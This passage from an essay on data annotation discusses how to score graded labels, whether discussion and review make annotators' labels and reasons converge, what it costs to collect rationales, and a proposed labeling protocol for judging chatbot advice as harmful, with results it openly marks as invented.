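Suppose annotators split two to one. A model that predicts exactly that split scores (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 0.56, while one that puts all its probability on the majority label scores 0.67, even though its prediction is further from the annotators' split. The distance measure in the table avoids this flaw because it is zero only when the predicted shares match the annotators' shares.

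Small differences in the table may also be due to chance, because each model was trained from a single random starting point. The paper's significance tests compare one metric with another, not graded training with majority training.

Graded rationales also lose information about whether annotators agree on reasons. If two annotators highlight only a slur and two highlight only a threat, the slur and the threat each get a weight of one half. Four annotators who all considered both, but each marked one at random, could produce the same weights. The average shows what share of annotators marked each word, but not whether they were split into two camps. Preserving their reasons requires keeping each annotator's rationale separate.

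### What discussion and review can resolve

Under prescriptive annotation, a disagreement means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Discussion can help establish which. Zhang and colleagues distinguish reducible noise from differences of opinion, which suggests first supplying missing context and more time. Disagreement that remains is more likely to be a matter of opinion.

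The ToxiREX review is the most useful evidence on whether annotators' reasons converge when they exchange views. After the three annotators saw one another's answers, they came to accept one another's reasons much more often than to give the same ones.

McDonnell and colleagues tested a cheaper form of exchange. One crowd worker judged a web page and copied a short passage to support the judgment. Reviewers then saw the label and the passage, and confirmed or changed the label. They report that review corrected 82% of first-stage errors and introduced none. That figure seems to describe the combined verdict of four reviewers, since it implies 96% accuracy, the published result for four. With one reviewer, accuracy was 85%, compared with 80% for a single worker who gave a rationale.

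The reviewers also agreed with one another more than independent workers did, with a kappa of 0.85 compared with 0.79. But some of that agreement may come from their having all seen the same first label and passage. Nobody compared the reasons the reviewers gave for their decisions.

Discussion can align annotators' labels without aligning their criteria, for instance if a less confident annotator defers. To find out whether the criteria also aligned, a team would have to collect labels and reasons independently before and after the discussion, and then test the annotators on new items. Neither study did this.

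Sometimes changing the task works better than discussion or a longer rulebook. In a 2018 study, Kutlu and colleagues had workers judge 370 pages both in random order and grouped by search topic. Grouping by topic raised the accuracy of the majority label from 67.3% to 78.1%, probably because workers could settle on a consistent threshold for relevance.

### What it costs to collect reasons

Asking annotators for a short excerpt can add almost no time to the task. McDonnell and colleagues collected five judgments on each of 700 web pages, with and without requiring annotators to copy two or three supporting sentences.

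| | Label only | Label and excerpt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one worker | 65% | 80% |
| Accuracy, majority of five | 84% | 92% |
| Kappa between workers | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Time per judgment, experienced workers | 27 seconds | 29 seconds |

The improvement came just from requiring an excerpt, since the researchers ignored the excerpts when calculating these scores. "Experienced" workers had completed at least 20 tasks. They were only 8% of the workers but made about half the judgments, and even they were slower at first.

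*Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) tested whether worker experience explained the gain in accuracy, using the 43% of the data that remained after a loss. Accuracy was higher when workers had to supply an excerpt, both among inexperienced workers (74.7% against 61.5%) and experienced ones (78.5% against 63%). Careless workers might still have avoided the task that required an excerpt, which would produce the same result. The benefit is also harder to define for subjective labels, which have no official answer to measure accuracy against.

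Other kinds of rationale take much longer to collect. In an earlier study of film reviews, which Kutlu and colleagues describe, marking the most important words and phrases doubled the annotation time. Each VariErr annotator spent about 26 hours on the first round and 15 on the second. Together, the four annotators spent nearly 20 minutes per item, whereas five excerpts from experienced crowd workers took under two and a half minutes.

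Discarding judgments because their rationales are unusual would defeat the purpose of collecting rationales. McDonnell and colleagues discarded judgments whose excerpts had little in common with anyone else's, which raised the accuracy of the combined label from 92% to 96%. In the 2018 study, the same filter lowered it from 79.9% to 77.9%. Even when the filter raises accuracy, it can remove an annotator who chose the right label for an unusual reason.

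### A protocol for one dataset

Suppose a team wants to label 1,000 pieces of chatbot advice as harmful or not harmful. Before collecting anything, the team should write down whether annotators are applying its policy or giving their own views, and how much disagreement it will accept. It could then collect the following:

- Five independent labels for each item. Annotators also tick every reason on a checklist that would be enough by itself, and add one sentence. If they are applying a policy, the checklist is its list of clauses.
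- Labels and reasons for 100 extra items on which the listed reasons conflict.
- A second round two weeks later, in which the same people repeat the extra items and 100 of the ordinary ones.
- Anonymous judgments of one another's explanations for 100 ordinary items, as in VariErr.

The first three steps need 6,500 labels. They would take about 52 hours at the experienced crowd workers' pace and about 340 hours at the VariErr annotators' pace, so the team should time a small pilot first. The explanation judgments would add about 20 hours.

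The team should report label alpha and how often annotators agree with themselves. It should report agreement on reasons only for pairs of annotators who chose the same label, and show results for the ordinary and extra items separately. Here are some invented results.

| Share of pairs with | Different annotators | Same annotator, two weeks apart |
|---|---|---|
| The same label, ordinary items | 92% | 94% |
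| At least one reason in common, when the labels match | 60% | 85% |
| The same label, extra items | 65% | 88% |

Suppose annotators also accept 90% of one another's explanations. Their different reasons are still a problem, because they disagree with one another on 35% of the extra items and with themselves on only 12%. The ordinary labels and the accepted explanations don't reveal this.

Each pattern calls for a different response.

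| Pattern | If the labels apply a policy | If the labels record views |
|---|---|---|
| Same label, different reasons, and labels on the extra items match | Keep the label and all the reasons | Keep the label and all the reasons |
| Same label, different reasons, and labels on the extra items split | Settle the rule and relabel the affected items | Report the groups separately |
| Same label, but an author later rejects their own reason | Drop the reason, and keep the label if another accepted reason supports it | Ask the author whether the label still stands |
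| Different labels, same reason | Clarify what the labels mean | Clarify what the labels mean |
| Different labels, and annotators accept each other's reasons | Decide which reason takes priority | Keep both labels |
| Annotators contradict themselves about as often as each other | Add context or time, then relabel | Add context or time before treating the difference as one of opinion |

The invented results fit the second row. Suppose the annotators disagree, as F and G did, about whether advice is harmful when it endangers someone other than the person who follows it. If the team is applying a policy, it should decide whether such advice counts as harmful, add the answer to the guidelines with examples, and relabel every item for which anyone ticked "harm to others". It should then test the annotators on new conflict items, because they could get the old ones right by remembering the examples.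 If the team is surveying views, it should publish each annotator's labels with their reasons, and report how many annotators count harm to others and how many do not.
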